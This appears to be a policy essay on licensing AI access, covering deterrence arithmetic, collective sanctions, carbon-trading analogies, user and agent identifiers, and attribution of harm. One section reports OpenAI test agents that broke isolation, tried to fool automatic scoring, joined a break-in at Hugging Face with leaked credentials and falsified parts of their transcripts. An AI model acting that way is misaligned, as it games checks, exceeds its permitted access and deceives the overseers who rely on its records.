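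In spring 2026 Anthropic let outsiders design their own studies with the tool. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each received results from about 250,000 conversations. They never saw the conversations. Anthropic could limit publication only to protect privacy, confidential information and safeguards, or to correct inaccuracies. A regulator could use a similar arrangement to measure misuse without collecting everyone's chats.

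The regulator would have to word its questions carefully. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that a model asked to name a problem in every conversation will find one, however trivial, and so overstate harm. It recommends including "nothing notable" as a possible answer. The paper's samples left out all Team and Enterprise customers and API users, so they could not have shown how often employees misuse company accounts.

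Rare misuse would be hard to see even among the customers whom the studies covered. If one conversation in 10,000 involved serious misuse, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 25 such conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such tools, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum size for a group. With that minimum, the system would discard all 25 even if it grouped them together. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London failed to identify any user from the published results, but they linked one group to a particular open-source project. Anthropic now plans to raise the minimum number of users per group substantially, which will protect privacy better but hide more kinds of rare misuse. A regulator trying to measure such misuse would need results from the version without minimums, and strict rules about who could see them.

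## Enforcing a licence

Suppose a random check reveals that someone on a company account is using a model to write fraudulent letters. The authority has to stop that person and discourage others. Its chances of success depend on how many parties it must watch, what they could lose, who a sanction affects, and how easily a banned party can return.

| Licensed unit | Parties to watch | What they could lose | Who else a sanction hits | Ways back after a ban |
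|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Data-centre operators and chip sellers | Costly buildings and future chip supplies | Every service that runs on the chips | Moving the chips to a new company |
| Deployment | Providers | Revenue and reputation | Every user of the model | Launching a similar service under another name |
| Account | Thousands or millions of customers | Anything from a free login to a firm's daily operations | Everyone who shares the account | Opening another account |
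| Individual user | Possibly more than a billion people | Savings, a career or liberty | Hardly anyone | A provider that doesn't check, a borrowed login or an open-weight model |

### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty deters someone who cares only about money if:

Chance of detection × penalty > gain

If a fraud brings in $10,000 and the authority catches 8% of such frauds, the penalty must exceed $10,000 ÷ 0.08, or $125,000, to make the fraud unprofitable on average. A $100,000 penalty would cost the fraudster an average of $8,000 per fraud, leaving an average gain of $2,000.

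A fraud should count as detected only if the offender actually pays the penalty. If a provider notices 40% of frauds, investigators identify the culprit in 40% of those cases, and half of those culprits pay, then offenders pay for only 8% of frauds. Doubling any one of these three rates would halve the penalty needed to deter fraud.

A $125,000 penalty only makes the crime unprofitable. If offenders should also bear the full cost of the harm, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of detection. A fraud that cost its victims $50,000 would then carry a $625,000 penalty.

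Few individuals could pay that much. Someone with $20,000 to lose will commit the $10,000 fraud unless the chance of detection is above 50%, however large the official fine. For a company with $5 million to lose, a chance of just over 0.2% would be enough to deter the fraud.

*A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1991) showed that when some people are richer than others, the best fine is usually less than the richest could pay, and may be less than most people could pay. An authority has to catch a fair share of poor offenders anyway, so it doesn't need ruinous fines for rich ones. The policy economists once argued was cheapest, fining offenders everything they own and catching very few of them, therefore generally fails when wealth varies.

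Prison can deter people who have no money, but it requires a criminal conviction. The threat of losing the licence can also deter fraud. If a security firm makes $2 million a year from work that depends on approved access, an 8% chance of losing that access for a year costs it $160,000 on average, which is 16 times the gain from the fraud.

An account ban costs its target much less if a new account is cheap. Suppose a replacement costs $50, including a phone number and setup time. If each fraud has an 8% chance of being detected, an account lasts for an average of 12.5 frauds, so bans add about $4 to the cost of each fraud.

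Deterrence therefore works best on licence holders with assets or a business to protect. Anthropic called the June directive against its models a misunderstanding but obeyed it the same evening. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion and that it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

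A company with that much to lose is also easy to bully. Kahn reports that some observers saw the directive as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which the company had tried to keep its models out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A licensing law would need to let companies challenge an order in court quickly, because few would risk defying it.

No fine will deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't expect to survive, so the authority has to rely on cutting off that person's access before they can act.

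### One offender and 99 colleagues

Suspending the 100-person company account in the earlier example would cut off 99 people along with the fraudster. In April 2026, Anthropic similarly suspended the more than 60 accounts of Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that Anthropic's message referred only vaguely to its usage policy and Belo could appeal only through an online form.

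Belo's staff relied on Claude for daily tasks and had stored their conversation histories there. Anthropic suspended access for 60 people without having found that any of them had broken its rules. They got access back after 15 hours, and the only apparent explanation was a false alarm. OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, also attributes the suspension to an error by automated safeguards.

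Collective sanctions make false alarms affect many more people. The scan described earlier flagged 90 misusers and about 1,000 honest people among a million users. If those flagged were spread randomly across the 10,000 company accounts, about 1,030 accounts would contain at least one of them. Suspending all those accounts would cut off about 103,000 people, or more than 1,100 honest users for every misuser.

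If a company gives each employee a separate login, the provider can respond more precisely by suspending only the login that sent the fraudulent requests. If all the requests come through a shared key, the provider could give the company a day to find and remove the offender before suspending the account. It could also block only the dangerous type of request in the meantime.

The threat of a collective sanction still gives the company a reason to supervise its staff. But the dishonest employee would keep the $10,000 while the company bore the loss. The employee will take the threat seriously only if the company is likely to dismiss or sue offenders.

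The threat of a penalty can also encourage a company to hide a breach. Suppose the authority discovers 8% of concealed breaches and fines the company $200,000 for each one it discovers. Hiding a breach then costs $16,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money will report a breach only if the fine for doing so is below $16,000, a discount of more than 92%.

Sanctions on a deployment, such as the June directive, affect even more people. Customers could still use Anthropic's less powerful models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, which probably spared many of them a stoppage like Belo's. If a regulator shut down a whole data centre, its users might have no similar alternative.

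### Returning after a ban

Banning an account does not stop its owner from opening another, as the campaigns to copy Claude showed. The networks behind those campaigns also spread their requests across Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms, according to Anthropic, so closing any one account could not stop them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Officials who took a week to consider each suspension would be too slow to stop a campaign like this.

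A personal ban works only if every provider checks identity. If nine out of ten similar providers check, a banned user can sign up with the tenth. Covering 90% of the market may therefore stop far fewer than 90% of banned users from returning. Even if all ten checked, the user could borrow a friend's login, though the friend would risk losing their own licence.

A ban that applied everywhere would also make mistakes more serious. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in the first half of 2026, and the people affected could use another company's chatbot while they waited. Under a universal ban they would have had no hosted model, so a licensing scheme with such bans would need quick appeals and perhaps a restricted model for people who had lost their licences.

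A large company that lost its licence would find it harder than a small one to return under a new name. A banned provider could move its staff, computers and customers to a new company, but the authority would probably notice and could refuse that company a licence. It would probably also recognise the buildings of a banned data-centre operator. To catch smaller operators that had changed their names, the authority would need to know who owned each applicant.

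A deposit could make starting again more expensive. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests that AI companies could pay a deposit on a model and get it back with interest if the model caused no safety problems during a set period. A similar deposit on an account would, on its own, have to exceed $125,000 to deter the $10,000 fraud. Large companies could afford this, but it would exclude most small firms and nearly all individuals.

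### Carbon at the refinery and in the home

Governments face a similar choice when they regulate carbon dioxide. They can do it upstream, where relatively few companies extract, refine or import fuel, or downstream, where millions of people burn it. In *The Design of a Carbon Tax*, Metcalf and Weisbach (2009) calculated that the United States could cover 80% of its greenhouse gas emissions by collecting a tax at fewer than 3,000 points. Extending the tax to some other sources would raise coverage to close to 90% at a modest extra cost.

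The country had 247 million registered motor vehicles but only 146 working oil refineries. A tax on refineries would therefore reach every driver who bought petrol from them, without anyone having to inspect individual vehicles. Coal came from 1,438 mines, and the 500 largest gas operators produced more than 93% of the gas.

Upstream regulation works because a given amount of fuel releases the same carbon wherever and whenever someone burns it, so officials can measure the fuel and calculate the emissions. The main exceptions are fuel that nobody burns, such as oil that becomes asphalt, and carbon that a power station captures and stores. Metcalf and Weisbach would give tax credits for these or leave them out of the tax.

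It also makes little economic difference who sends the money to the government. A refinery that pays the tax raises its prices, so drivers have a reason to use less petrol even though they never file a carbon tax return. The Niskanen Center points out that carbon-pricing schemes apply at different points in the supply chain but all rely on the same flow of carbon from fuel.

In 2008 the British government published a study of the downstream alternative, personal carbon trading. Every adult would get an equal free allowance and would give up part of it when buying petrol or household energy. Some versions also covered flights. People who used little energy could sell what they had left to people who used more. The government's cost estimates appear in Fawcett, in *Personal carbon trading*:

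| Scheme | Cost to set up | Annual running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Personal carbon trading | £700 million to £2 billion | £1 billion to £2 billion |
| Upstream trading | £50 million to £100 million | £50 million |

The personal scheme would therefore cost 20 to 40 times as much to run. BIEE's *Personal Carbon Trading* (2008), a set of slides on the study, gives a central estimate of £52 in costs and £3.50 in benefits for each of 50 million participants. The calculation also covered people's time, which would be worth about £1 billion a year if each participant spent four hours on the scheme.

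The benefit was so small because an upstream scheme would already have raised the price of fuel. The personal scheme's only additional advantage was to make people more aware of their emissions, which the study assumed would cut energy use by 0–5%. Defra, the environment department, concluded that the idea was "ahead of its time" (*Personal carbon trading evaluation published*, 2008), but said it might reconsider if the costs or the value of the carbon savings changed.

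These were early estimates for a scheme that nobody had built. Fawcett cites a later analysis in which running costs of £0.5 billion to £1 billion were considered equally plausible, which would still be 10 to 20 times the upstream figure. She accepts that personal trading would cost more but argues that it could change habits in ways a price rise would not. In its *Fifth Report*, the Environmental Audit Committee regretted the government's decision to wind down its research and argued that the public might accept personal allowances more readily than green taxes.

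The British figures show that dealing with everyone individually can be expensive. An AI licence might cost more per person than a carbon allowance if officials had to consider each applicant's character, or less if applicants only had to pass an online identity check. But the estimate of the benefits does not apply to AI licences, because an upstream AI rule cannot do what a fuel tax does.

Burning a litre of petrol releases about 2.3 kilograms of carbon dioxide, whatever the journey is for, so a refinery's records are enough to estimate how much its customers will emit. A data centre's records, as explained earlier, do not show what its customers intend.

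Raising the price of compute would not help much either. At $3 an hour, the 25 seconds of chip time for the long conversation in the earlier example would cost about two cents. If the price doubled, a fraudster hoping for $10,000 would not notice the extra two cents, though a student might over many essays. Harmful uses would often be among the last to stop, because they bring in the most money.

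An upstream licence can still reduce misuse if, like the deployment licences discussed earlier, it requires providers to screen requests and cut off offenders. But this shifts much of the work of monitoring people from the government to the providers, whereas a fuel tax requires little such monitoring.

### Tradable compute permits

Despite these differences, two proposals published in 2026 would apply carbon trading to AI. Christoph, in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, wants regulators to limit the total compute available for high-stakes training runs. Developers would need permits for their share and could buy or sell them. Independent evaluators would judge each developer's safeguards, and the regulator would adjust the number of permits accordingly:

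Permits needed = compute used × risk multiplier

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would need permits for 8 × 10^25 FLOP with a multiplier of 0.8, and for nearly twice as many, 1.5 × 10^26, with a multiplier of 1.5. Developers would therefore save money by making their models safer, if the evaluators could measure safety well enough to set the multiplier.

Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme. If a developer could save $5 million by avoiding permits and audits caught 8% of cheats, the penalty would have to exceed $62.5 million. The companies that train the largest models could pay that, so this kind of enforcement would work better for them than for individual users.

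Christoph acknowledges that "compute is not harm" and treats permits as one part of a wider system that would include incident reports and rules for particular uses. Regulators would have to decide which training runs were high-stakes and stop developers from splitting them to stay below the threshold. They would also have to prevent governments from using the monitoring to spy on private research. Even the European carbon market, which deals with a simpler quantity, issued too many permits at first and the price crashed, although emissions under the scheme have since fallen by roughly 47%.

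*AI Cap-and-Trade* would instead limit the power that companies use to run finished models. It aims to save energy and help small companies compete, and preventing misuse is not its purpose. Each large company would receive free allowances according to this formula:

Allowances = amount of computing × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor

The benchmark is the power that a reasonably efficient company would need for each operation. Companies that used less could sell their spare allowances. If a company broke the rules, the regulator could punish it by lowering its assistance factor the following year.

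The paper also works out how much computing a company would choose to do. Let a be the cost of a unit of computing, b the price of an allowance for it, and k a number that describes how quickly a model improves with more computing. The company would use:

(k ÷ (a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

Without the scheme, b is zero. If k is 1 and allowances cost as much as the computing, the company's use falls by 29%. This calculation treats the company's free allocation as fixed, but the formula above gives more allowances to companies that do more computing. If extra computing this year earned extra allowances next year, the reduction would be smaller.

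The allowances are free mainly because companies might otherwise move to countries without the scheme. The paper also considers the objections that regulation could slow economic growth and weaken national security.

Neither scheme is well suited to deciding who should have access. Someone who wants to misuse a model can buy permits like anyone else, or use a service whose provider already has them. A regulator that cares about the holder's character would have to approve each sale, and would lose some of the speed and simplicity that make trading attractive.

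### Phone companies and radio amateurs

Radio licensing combines several of these units. In the United States, a mobile phone company holds licences from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to use particular frequencies. These licences cover its customers' phones, so the customers don't need their own, but an amateur radio operator has to pass an exam and hold a personal licence.

The difference makes sense because a phone company has much more control over its customers' equipment. The network sets each phone's frequency and transmitting power, and the company can disconnect a phone that causes trouble. Amateurs choose their own frequencies and may build their own transmitters, so their skill matters more. They must also transmit a personal call sign at least every ten minutes during a conversation, which helps others identify the source of any interference.

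Most people who use a hosted AI model are like phone customers, because the provider sets the safeguards and can cut off their access. Security researchers who use a model with fewer safeguards are more like radio amateurs, because more depends on their own judgement. This makes a personal licence easier to justify for them.

A phone company's spectrum licence deals mainly with interference between signals. Telephone fraud causes no interference, so other laws deal with it. An AI provider would have a harder job than the phone company because it would have to judge what people were trying to do.

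Tom Wheeler, who chaired the FCC from 2013 to 2017, thinks spectrum licences alone protected the public poorly. He writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) that broadcasting licences were supposed to encourage competition, fairness and a variety of voices. Over time, the industry persuaded the government to weaken or remove many of these conditions. The licences kept out competitors, and the holders used their profits to gain political influence.

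Wheeler would prefer enforceable standards for everyone who offers AI, and a new federal agency to oversee them. The FCC already regulates some products this way. Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy, had to meet the FCC's limits because it gave off a weak radio signal, but nobody had to compete for a scarce licence to make or use such a toy.

His account rests on his experience at one agency, and part of it applies less well to AI. The FCC often has to exclude someone because two stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering, whereas an AI regulator could license every provider that met its standards. His warning about the conditions is harder to dismiss, because AI companies also have the money to lobby for weaker rules once licensed. Standards without a licence would face the same pressure, but would at least not shield established companies from new competitors.

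The FCC also has to catch people who broadcast without a licence. Its staff search for them in vehicles with direction-finding equipment, and while Tom Wheeler was chairman they traced one pirate station to a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expects "pirate AI" to be a similar problem because anyone can download an open model. It would be harder to police, since someone can run a model in an attic without broadcasting a signal that the authorities could trace.

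## Attributing harm to someone

An investigator who traces an attack to an AI model still has to establish which system carried it out, who directed that system, and who should answer for the harm. These may be different parties. If an employee asks an AI agent to tidy a client's files and the agent deletes them, the agent did the damage and the employee directed the agent, but the client will probably demand payment from the employer.

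Licensing records can help answer the first two questions. The third is a matter of law and policy, and a legislature may decide to hold someone responsible even if they neither directed the system nor knew what it was doing.

### From a letter to an employer

Suppose a bank receives a fraudulent letter, and an investigator believes someone wrote it with a hosted model. Tracing the letter to a person and an employer takes five steps, any of which can fail.

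| Step | Where the evidence is | How the trail can break |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to session | The provider's stored conversations | The provider kept no copy, or the fraudster rewrote the text |
| Session to key or login | The provider's request logs | Several people or programs use the same key |
| Key or login to account | The provider's customer records | A thief is using the key |
| Account to person | The customer's staff and device records | Colleagues share a login |
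| Person to employer | Contracts and work instructions | The person was acting privately |

Technical evidence may show which model was involved, but that alone doesn't identify the user. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that all agents starting from the same release share a version tag and a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. A match could narrow the search to one release and still leave millions of possible users.

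A compute licence identifies the data-centre operator. The operator's rental records can usually be traced only to the provider, because many users share the same chips. A deployment licence identifies the provider directly. An account licence identifies the customer, which is enough to attribute harm to a person if the customer is one person working alone.

An individual licence identifies the person whose login the system accepted, but someone else may have typed the request. The licence also does not show whether an employer told the licence holder to make the request.

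### One suspect in a hundred

In the earlier example, someone on a 100-person company account used a model to write fraudulent letters. If the provider's records identify only the account and the investigator knows nothing else, each employee has a 1 in 100 chance of being the culprit, which is too low to justify accusing anyone.

Other facts can shorten the list. If the letters quote a confidential client file that only five employees can open, the chance for each rises to 1 in 5. If the requests came from the office and only two of the five were there at the time, it rises to 1 in 2 for those two. A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely to be true than not, so even this evidence would not quite be enough against either employee.

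These figures assume that the culprit works for the company. Let q be the chance that an outsider was using the account and N the number of employees still under suspicion. If nothing else separates those employees:

Chance for each employee = (1 − q) ÷ N

With two suspects and a 20% chance that a thief had the key, the chance that any given employee was responsible falls to 40%. The facts that shortened the list came from the company's files, so the investigator would have needed the company's cooperation or a court order to get them.

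### A code for each end user

Companies can make this search easier by labelling each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that apps built on its models send a "safety identifier", a stable code for each user. OpenAI's *How to incorporate a safety identifier* suggests making the code by hashing the person's username or email address, which turns it into a scrambled string that is always the same for the same input. OpenAI can then see that 40 requests came from one user without receiving the user's name. For visitors who haven't logged in, the app can send a code for the session instead, although that may not link one visit to the next.

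The codes are optional, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, but they can protect a company's other users. If OpenAI detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may temporarily cut off the user responsible. Without codes, it may cut off the whole organisation. In the language-tutoring app described earlier, one learner's activity could then interrupt lessons for the other 199,999. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes similar codes to Anthropic and Meta as well.

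A safety identifier links requests from the same end user, but it is only as reliable as the app developer who assigns it. A careless developer might give everyone the same identifier, and a dishonest one might give a favoured customer a new identifier every day. The police would have to ask the developer who the user is, and the developer may have only an email address.

A provider can also use the codes to build up a record of one person's requests over months. Hashing an email address doesn't fully hide it, because anyone with a list of likely addresses can hash each one and look for a match. An app can prevent this by including a secret value in the calculation. But if each app uses a different secret, the provider can't tell when the same person is using several apps.

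### Identifiers for agents

A code for the end user doesn't show which of that user's agents took a given action. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session. Accounts and API keys are too coarse, because one account may run hundreds of sessions that behave differently. Along with the identifier, the agent could present information about its safety record and links to any agents it created or that created it.

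Chan and colleagues give the example of a person who sets up an agent to make scam phone calls. The agent creates several others, perhaps with different providers, that also make calls. The telephone company records the identifier of every agent that uses its service. When victims complain, the police follow the links back to the first agent and ask its provider who was using it. Chan and colleagues admit that the police could probably do the same by tracing network addresses, so the identifiers might save time but not make a new kind of investigation possible.

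The system works only if the telephone company can tell that an identifier is genuine and belongs to the agent presenting it. A criminal could alter an identifier on its way to the company, invent one and claim that a respectable provider had issued it, or attach someone else's real identifier to a different agent. Digital signatures and encrypted connections offer some protection. But investigators who trusted identifiers too much could accuse an innocent user, who might lack the money or expertise to prove the system wrong. Chan and colleagues therefore say that an identifier should probably never be the only evidence.

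People can also avoid the links by copying the first agent's instructions into a new session by hand, which would leave the provider with no record connecting that session to the first agent. A person who runs an open-weight model has no provider to issue an identifier. Telephone companies and banks could still require identifiers, but this would shut out honest people who run their own models unless they had an easy way to get one.

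Chan and colleagues recommend only limited trials, mainly for agents that make large payments or contact people. They are also concerned about privacy, because when and where an agent was active may be enough to identify its user, and a government could force a provider to reveal which account was behind the agent.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which has some of the same authors, proposes adding identity binding, which links an agent to a person or company. It compares this to a number plate, which lets the authorities, but not other drivers, find a car's keeper. An intermediary, like the trustee described earlier, could hold the names. An agent may be linked to several parties, such as the employee who runs it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both.

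### Signed permission

A website may know who owns an AI agent but not whether the owner allowed it to act. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three digital tokens to establish both. The first identifies the user, much as a Google login does, and the second identifies the agent. The user signs the third, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long. An airline's website could check all three before selling the agent a ticket.

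Agents often pass work to other agents, so they must also pass on permission to do it, without expanding that permission. Some systems use cryptography to ensure that each agent can pass on only permissions it already has, according to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026). A travel-planning agent allowed to spend $500 could let a hotel-booking agent spend $200, but not $600.

Payment companies have developed this idea furthest. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a Google protocol that ties the user's signed permission to the contents of a particular purchase, and a Visa protocol that lets shops confirm which agent they are dealing with. If a customer later denies having ordered a $900 television, the shop can show the signed permission.

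The signature proves that the user gave permission, but not that the user read the request carefully or that the agent stayed within its limits. South and colleagues warn that people who face too many approval requests start agreeing to everything. The company that confirms the user's identity could also track the agent from one website to the next and build a detailed profile of its owner.

Signed permission tokens work best when the other party can insist on seeing them. A shop can refuse an agent that has no token, but an agent attacking a hospital's computers won't present one. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged in its November update that such schemes were at an early stage and that it was too soon to know whether they would work at scale.

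### The attack on Hugging Face

Two cases in 2026 show how little investigators can learn from a personal licence, even when they have plenty of records. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. Many had received tasks that a mistake had made impossible, and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scoring.

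OpenAI traced the attack fairly easily to two models, chiefly an internal research model that it never intended to release. Dividing responsibility among the 700 agents is much harder. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. Linking each agent to its creator would not have revealed these relationships, because OpenAI had started the agents separately and they recruited one another afterwards.

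The logs were not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts that METR examined. METR also had too much material to analyse without AI agents, which it described as often unreliable.

No human appears to have ordered the attack. METR describes agents that joined in although they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. OpenAI calls the models' actions "unintended", and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company did not know at the time what the models were doing. If OpenAI's staff had needed personal licences, the records would have identified whoever started the evaluation. But that person had ordered a test, and might have had a clean licence and the right qualifications.

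The agents used login details that other people had accidentally exposed on the internet. If Hugging Face had required a personal AI licence for every account, its records might have misled investigators by leading them first to those people, who had been careless at worst.

OpenAI is the obvious party to answer for the attack, since it built the models, ran the computers and switched off some safeguards for the test. Whether it was at fault depends largely on what its staff did beforehand. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about an earlier evaluation, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI made some repairs and restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The break-in followed between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July and told Hugging Face the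 next day. It now accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

The organisation made these decisions, probably through different employees. Licensing the company's internal deployments would fit this case better than licensing each engineer, because it would make one party responsible for the whole sequence. A licence that applied only to public releases would not have covered the main model.

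### The Binance theft

People did direct the attack on Binance, but they weren't the authorised users. On 29 October 2026 thieves took more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. According to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the thieves had deceived an employee with a fake job interview and taken control of the employee's work computer. They then used that computer and one of Binance's AI tools to take over two colleagues' computers.

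A check on who was using the tool might well have shown an approved employee on an approved machine. The employee's personal licence would have been valid, and the trail would have led to that employee, who was one of the victims. Even a physical security key gives much less protection once an attacker controls the computer its owner has logged in to.

The evidence against the culprits seems to have come from elsewhere. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that the FBI blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor and said it had seen the group converting the stolen assets into another cryptocurrency. North Korea rejects the accusation. Even if the FBI is right, a licensing authority could do little to the thieves, because they had no licence to revoke.

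Limits on the tool itself might have helped more. South and colleagues argue that an agent with fixed limits on the files and services it can reach will stay within them even if someone tricks the model. The same limits could restrict a thief who takes over an honest user's session, as long as the thief can't change the limits.

Binance says it is repaying all customers who lost money, according to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), so they don't have to wait for anyone to catch the thieves. Whether the developers of the AI tool should share that cost depends partly on whether the tool was defective. ITPro says the attackers exploited a flaw in it, while The Block says only that they used it.

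Holding the deceived employee responsible for everything done on that computer would be harsh and could make future attacks worse. The security executive Ori Segal warned that employees may delay reporting an attack if they would have to admit to looking for another job on a work device. Segal wants companies to promise in advance not to punish people who report attacks, according to UA.News' *Expert says Binance’s internal AI was used in hack*. A licensing law would need a similar promise, because an employee who expected to lose a licence would have another reason not to report the attack.

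### The captain and the passengers

Charter boat captains have long disputed whether they should be held responsible for other people's offences. If a passenger breaks the rules by keeping an undersized fish, the captain may be fined. *Law Enforcement/For-Hire Workshop* (Loftus, Montañez et al., 2019) reports on a November 2018 meeting in Philadelphia, where the Mid-Atlantic Fishery Management Council brought captains, officials and enforcement officers together to discuss the problem.

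NOAA's enforcement office told the workshop that offences on a boat carrying several people "may be attributable to the owner and operator". The passenger may be responsible as well. The office gave much the same answer when asked who would be to blame if a deckhand put one fish too many in a passenger's cool box. An officer can therefore act against the captain without proving who caught which fish.

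There are practical reasons for this. The captain knows the rules, is easy to find and has a business to protect. Passengers on these boats have no permits of their own for the authorities to revoke, and visitors from another state may ignore a fine because they don't expect to come back.

The captains' main complaint is that they have responsibility without power. A federal permit gives them no more right to search a cool box than any private citizen has. When they asked whether they could use force against a passenger who refused a search, NOAA advised them to consult their own lawyers and report suspected offences. A captain can usually see what everyone keeps on a boat with six passengers, but not on one with 40, even with two deckhands to help.

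Officers consider whether a captain has tried to make passengers obey the rules, but captains can't know in advance how much effort is enough because the law sets no standard. The workshop recommended a list of good practices, which might include displaying the rules, announcing them several times a day and giving passengers something to measure their fish with. A captain who did all this would have evidence of taking care.

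Massachusetts officials suggested putting each passenger's fish in a numbered bag so that an officer who found an illegal fish could connect it to a particular angler. The bags would serve much the same purpose as OpenAI's safety identifiers and have the same weakness, because the crew could put a fish in the wrong bag.

Some participants preferred a single limit for the whole boat, equal to the sum of the passengers' individual limits. Small parties often share their catch anyway, and officers would only have to count the fish. A provider can likewise cap a company's total use without knowing who is responsible for each request. But the total matters less for AI, because a single request may do most of the harm.

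### Making the intermediary answer

An AI provider can stop misuse more easily than a charter captain can, because it can usually read requests and refuse them without physically restraining anyone. This makes it fairer to hold the provider responsible for misuse it could have stopped.

Victims are also more likely to be compensated if the intermediary is liable. In the earlier fraud example, offenders paid a penalty for only 8% of frauds. If 100 frauds cost their victims $50,000 each, and offenders repaid the full loss in 8% of cases, the victims would recover $400,000 out of $5 million. A law making the intermediary pay the remaining $4.6 million would compensate every victim and give the intermediary a reason to spend money on preventing fraud.

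It would also give the intermediary a reason to turn people away. Suppose the intermediary makes $200 a year from each customer of a certain kind, and one in 100 of them will commit a $50,000 fraud. Compensation would then average $500 per customer. Unless the intermediary can raise its prices or identify the fraudster, it will refuse all 100, although 99 are honest and may value the service at far more than $500. Small firms and independent researchers would probably suffer most, since they have the least evidence that they can be trusted.

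A provider that has to pay only for misuse it knew about has an incentive to avoid checking for misuse and to keep few records. If it has to pay for all misuse, even a careful provider will pay for crimes it could not have detected. A legal standard of reasonable care avoids both problems, but only if the authority explains what reasonable care means, and the captains were still waiting for that explanation. The standard would also need regular revision, or companies would keep following an old checklist while criminals found ways around it.

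The provider knows how its model behaves and which safeguards it has, while a company that builds on the model, such as the tutoring company, knows what its app is for and has its users' contact details. An employer with 100 staff knows its users better than the tutoring company can know its 200,000 learners.

A tribunal held Air Canada liable for wrong information that its website's chatbot gave a customer, because the chatbot was part of the airline's own service. South and colleagues connect the case with an older rule called apparent authority, under which a business may have to honour what its representative does if an outsider reasonably believes that the business gave permission. How far this rule covers AI agents is uncertain. The Air Canada decision is also weak support for making a tutoring company pay when a learner secretly uses its app to write fraudulent letters, because the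 victims never dealt with the company.

A law could divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The provider would be responsible for poor safeguards and ignoring warnings. The company would be responsible for failing to label its users, leaving former employees with access, and giving an agent more power than its task required.

The law could also borrow from the British speed-camera rule, under which a car's keeper must tell the police who was driving. A company that could show from its records which employee sent the fraudulent letters would have a partial defence, and one that couldn't would pay the whole cost. Companies would then have a reason to give each employee a separate login. The records would have to be good enough to test in court, because a company facing a large bill might be tempted to blame a junior employee.

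A small company might still be unable to pay. The law could require insurance, as many countries do for drivers, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* mentions insurers among the parties that might take on responsibility for an agent's actions. Insurers would charge careless companies more if they could identify them. But someone who misuses an open-weight model at home is unlikely to be insured.
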